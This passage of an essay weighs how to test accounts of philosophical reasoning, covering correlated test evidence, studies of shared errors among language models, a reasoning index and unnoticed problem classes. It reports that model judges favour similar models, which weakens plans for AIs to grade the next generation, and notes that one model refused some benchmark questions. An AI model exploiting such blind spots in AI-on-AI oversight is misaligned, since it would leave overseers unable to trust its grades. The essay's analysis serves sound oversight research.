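compared with 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for a correct one. The four passes together have a likelihood ratio of about 5, where independent tests would have given 81.

| Tests passed | Confidence if independent | Confidence if all rest on the same intuitions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 35% |
| 4 | 90% | 36% |

Passing a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave her confidence at 36%, because the copies pass as often as a correct account does. Passing a much weaker test that doesn't depend on philosophers' intuitions would raise it. If a correct account passes that test 60% of the time and an incorrect one passes 30% of the time, whether or not it is a copy, her confidence would rise to 53%.

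A failure also lowers confidence less when the tests share a source. If the account passes three independent tests and fails the fourth, the evaluator's confidence drops from 75% to 30%. If all four tests rest on the same intuitions, her confidence drops only from 35% to 32%. After three passes on such tests, nearly all the remaining accounts are either correct or copy those intuitions, and the two kinds fail equally often.

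Her starting point of 10% is also open to dispute, because there may be no correct way to do philosophy, as Dai grants in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. If she gives that a 50% chance, then starting at 10% means she is 20% confident that the account is correct if any account can be. The four tests can't rule out that no method is right, since an account that copied philosophers' habits would pass them even then.

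The tester could estimate some of these numbers by running all four tests on accounts she knows to be wrong, such as the positivist algorithm. About one wrong account in 123 should pass all four if the tests are independent, and about one in eight if they share intuitions as in the example. Forty wrong accounts would usually be enough to tell the difference. But philosophers can only supply accounts they recognise as wrong, and she should worry most about accounts with mistakes they haven't noticed. So if few of the forty pass, she has learned something about the errors philosophers know of and very little about the ones they haven't noticed.

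### Systems that make the same mistakes

Bentham's Bulldog suggests getting AIs to do philosophy in several ways and trusting the answers on which they converge, since similar answers from very different approaches would be evidence that the approaches were tracking the truth. This is the argument from the Church–Turing case, and it works only if the approaches' errors are independent.

Nobody has several broad formal accounts to compare, but researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, with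 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company made the same errors somewhat more often, as did models with the same architecture. After allowing for both, Kim and colleagues still found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

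Comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates how much those errors come from common sources. Exam questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer, and two students who had never met might both choose it. It matters little to a tester whether systems agree because of shared training or because a wrong answer is especially plausible, since either way their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

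Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Their measure is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 81 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3, so they would agree on about 81.3. If instead they are both right on 87 and give the same wrong answer on 4, they agree on 91, and κ is (0.91 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. Independent models would score 0. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it distinguishes a confident answer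 from a near tie.

On this measure too, models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' actual accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.

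They also found that a strong model gains more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two make different mistakes. This is a problem for the plan to have each generation of AIs grade the next, since the two generations would have similar training and might share most of their errors.

Shared errors can cancel the benefit of a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If the models had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time even if each model had been right only 75% of the time. The researchers could use the answer key to find the best single model, which a tester in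 philosophy can't do.

All of this evidence is about language models, not formal accounts. Formal accounts might do better, because their designers can deliberately start from different places, or worse, if the designers have all read the same books. Bentham's Bulldog points out that AIs trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions. He means this as reassurance, since even an AI that can't feel pain might then recognise that pointless pain is bad. But it also means that such an AI's agreement with philosophers may not be independent evidence.

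A tester can check whether two formal accounts share errors by running both on problems with known answers, such as those in probability or physics, and counting how often they give the same wrong answer. Many shared errors would be a reason to treat their agreement about ethics as little more than one opinion. Finding few would be weaker evidence that the accounts are independent, because they could make different mistakes in physics and still rely on the same moral intuitions.

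### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

One team has already combined several of these tests into a single number, though for language models and not formal accounts. The Conceptual Reasoning Index of Cooper and colleagues is a weighted average: 60% for judging arguments (LMCA), 20% for consistency (ACCoRD) and 20% for working out what decision theories imply (DTBench). On each part, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score. They put the realistic ceiling at about 85 for LMCA, where the human ratings are noisy, and at about 100 for the other two, which gives

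> 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the leading score in August 2026, at 73.6, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 2.1 points. The team plans to add tests, retire those that models have nearly mastered, and perhaps change the weights, so a later score may not be comparable with this one.

The average hides how a model earned its score. Two invented models show how much difference this can make:

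| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments | 60 | 75 |
| Consistency | 90 | 50 |
| Decision theory | 98 | 93 |
| **Index (60/20/20)** | **73.6** | **73.6** |
| With equal weights | 82.7 | 72.7 |
| With weights 80/10/10 | 66.8 | 74.3 |

Model A rarely contradicts itself but is mediocre at judging arguments. Model B judges arguments much better, but its opinions are inconsistent. The index ranks them equal, equal weights put A well ahead, and a heavier weight on arguments puts B ahead. Someone who wants help finding objections would probably prefer B, while someone who plans to act on a model's stated probabilities should worry about its consistency.

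An average also lets a strong result on one test make up for failure on another. A model that rated arguments at random but was perfect on the other two tests would score 40. But in the calculation with odds, a result that a correct account could never produce reduces the tester's confidence in the account to zero, however well it did on other tests. So if a theorem prover finds a contradiction in a formal account, the tester should reject that version rather than lower its score, though she can still test a repaired version, as logicians did with Gödel's axioms.

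The three parts also aren't entirely separate sources of evidence, because Cooper and Oesterheld supplied most of the answers for both LMCA and DTBench. This matters little for decision theory or consistency, where anyone can check the answers by working them out, but it matters more for the argument ratings, which make up 60% of the index. The confidence interval doesn't account for systematic errors in those ratings.

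Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some questions, and the researchers used Opus 5's answers in their place, so Fable 5's reported score partly reflects Opus 5's performance. Fable 5 was Anthropic's top performer on many other benchmarks but not on this index, and the same was true of two other companies' leading models. This suggests that the index measures something the usual benchmarks miss, though it doesn't show that it measures philosophical ability.

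### Problems nobody knows to test

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a way of combining tests without first agreeing on what philosophy is. People would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check them against one another and against human conclusions withheld from the models. Models could agree without giving identical answers, as long as one produced an answer that the others rated acceptable and not disastrous. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, and also agreed with people who had reasoned under protected conditions, people could choose an action that most of the models rated as good. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but called the optimism "not well justified and possibly motivated".

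Dai replied that the models could easily fail on entire classes of philosophical problems without anyone finding out, because nobody had yet realised that those classes existed and so nobody would know to test for them. He allowed that the plan could work but thought it much riskier than two alternatives. One was to understand what people are doing, or should be doing, in philosophy at least as well as we now understand mathematics and science. The other was to put leading AI researchers and philosophers in a safe environment, without time pressure, where they could decide for themselves when to hand work over to some other process.

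Decision theory shows how this could happen. Before Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, a tester could have tried a theory of rational choice on hundreds of bets, insurance policies and business decisions, and held back as many as she liked for a final test. In such cases your choice usually isn't evidence about facts it doesn't influence, so evidential and causal decision theory recommend the same choice. She could have found that both theories matched human judgment every time, and had no reason to suspect that they recommend different choices when somebody can predict what you will do, as in Newcomb's problem.

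Dai's objection is strongest against checking with held-out human reasoning, because people can only hold back what they have thought about. It is weaker against comparing models with each other. A program that ran both theories on thousands of randomly generated decision problems might have found a case like Newcomb's without anyone having imagined one. But the program would have to be able to describe a choice and a fact that are linked without either causing the other. If its designers had assumed that choices are linked only to their effects, it could not have found the case.

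The tester could also hold back whole classes of problem instead of single questions. She might have someone design an account without considering infinite quantities, and then test it on problems about them. If it failed on two of eight classes held back, she would expect it to fail on some fraction of the classes that nobody has discovered yet. Her estimate of that fraction would be rough and probably too optimistic, because a class that people noticed early may be easier than one they have overlooked for centuries. Designers would also find it hard to ignore problems they already know.

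Dai has raised a related difficulty about decision theory. To verify that an AI has no decision-theoretic flaws, you would want a formal definition of a flaw, but that definition might itself be flawed. Researchers would then have to search the AI, or the definition, for anything people would recognise as a mistake, and no amount of searching could rule out another one. The same worry applies to a battery of tests for philosophical reasoning, which is in effect a definition of a flaw.

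Dai guesses that this may be less serious for philosophical method than for decision theory. He suspects that correct philosophical reasoning has the larger "basin of attraction", the range of starting points from which a process ends up at a given result. People plausibly reason well enough to correct their own methods over time, but it seems clear to him that the decision theory they start with would not correct itself. If he is right, the tester need not find every flaw, because someone following a nearly correct account would find the rest.

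His evidence is a judgment about how well people reason, and it is hard to check. The computer runs of reflective equilibrium, in which most pairs of starting positions ended in conflict, count slightly against a large basin, although they varied people's opinions and not their methods. If an account can revise itself, the tester could damage one of its rules, let it examine its own method, and see whether it repairs the rule. Success would show that the account can return to its starting point, but not that the starting point was right.

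### Choosing the tests is philosophical work too

Anyone who builds a battery of tests has to decide whether experts' intuitions are evidence, how much simplicity should count, and whether consistency should make up 20% or 50% of the score. These are philosophical questions, and a broad enough account would imply its own answers to them.

A tester who marks down complicated accounts of ethics either assumes that there are moral truths or needs some other reason for preferring simplicity, such as ease of use. Statisticians penalise overfitted curves because simpler ones tend to predict better. Carlsmith considers someone who thinks that ethics consists of what we decide to do and contains no independent truth. Such a person can ask why anyone would "import map-making norms into a domain with no territory". On that view, an account that matches all your verdicts is not flawed for having many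 exceptions.

Philosophers' views about method also depend on their views about particular subjects. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2024) asks how his metaphilosophy relates to his philosophy. Someone who agrees with him that a quick rule of thumb misleads people about baldness has a reason to give less weight to agreement with common verdicts. A philosopher who thinks the common verdict about baldness is right will think that doing so discounts good evidence.

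There are three obvious places to start, and Roderick Chisholm's work on the problem of the criterion made the first two familiar.

The tester can start from particular judgments and keep the tests that agree with the verdicts she is surest of. She drops a test if "always lie" scores well on it. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* described a similar route to a theory of philosophical reasoning. Philosophers would first make a lot of progress on individual problems. They would then notice "generators" that produce good solutions in one field after another, such as translating a problem into one of a few standard forms and solving that. Finally, they would find reasons to expect the generators to work on new problems. The commenter thought this order more likely because automating a skill is usually harder than exercising it. For example, people could walk long before they could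 program a robot to walk.

This approach works only if the initial judgments are mostly right. The positivists, for example, would have kept exactly the tests on which an account scored well for dismissing metaphysics.

A tester can start from a general method, such as updating by Bayes' theorem or trusting whatever forecasts best, and accept its results. Dai's reply to the commenter supports this order. It may be easier to understand a general class of problems than one hard member of it, as when a programmer gives an AI a good decision theory and the AI solves a decision problem that the programmer doesn't understand. He added that people already know the equivalent of walking, since they can do philosophy, only very slowly. Similarly, looking for an algorithm to factor a large number is much easier than trying to factor it by hand. But if an algorithm gives 89 and 97 as the factors of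 8,633, you can multiply them to check. Philosophical answers have no such check, so a tester who started with the wrong method might never find out. Bayes' theorem wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it takes the prior and the likelihood ratios as given.

The tester starts with some weights and some judgments about which reasoners are good, and she can adjust both. If her index ranks a glib reasoner above a careful one, she either changes the weights or reconsiders her opinion of the two reasoners. *Classifying the One Hundred Topics and SubTopics* sorts topics in philosophy into categories such as ethics and metaphysics. Its method for checking the boundaries between categories can show where a classification goes wrong, but it is "basically an equilibrium method" and "doesn't rule out other equilibria". Similarly, two testers could each reach a stable set of weights and rank the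 same accounts differently, as happened with models A and B.

Adjusting both also favors a formal model of reflective equilibrium, because the tester would be using that model's method to choose the tests.

I think adjusting both is the best of the three, mainly because only then can either the method or the judgments turn out to be wrong. The tester still has to choose between equilibria, but she can limit the damage by not choosing alone. Before anyone runs the accounts, she could ask people who disagree about method to set their own weights: a follower of Williamson, a defender of common verdicts, and someone who trusts only forecasting records. If one account beats another under every set of weights, the disagreement about method doesn't matter for that comparison. An account that scores higher on every test will always win under every set. Neither Model A nor Model B would beat the other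 under every set, so a report on them should give both rankings and the weights that produce them.

Even a unanimous ranking covers only the tests on the list, and the people she asked may all have left out the same one.
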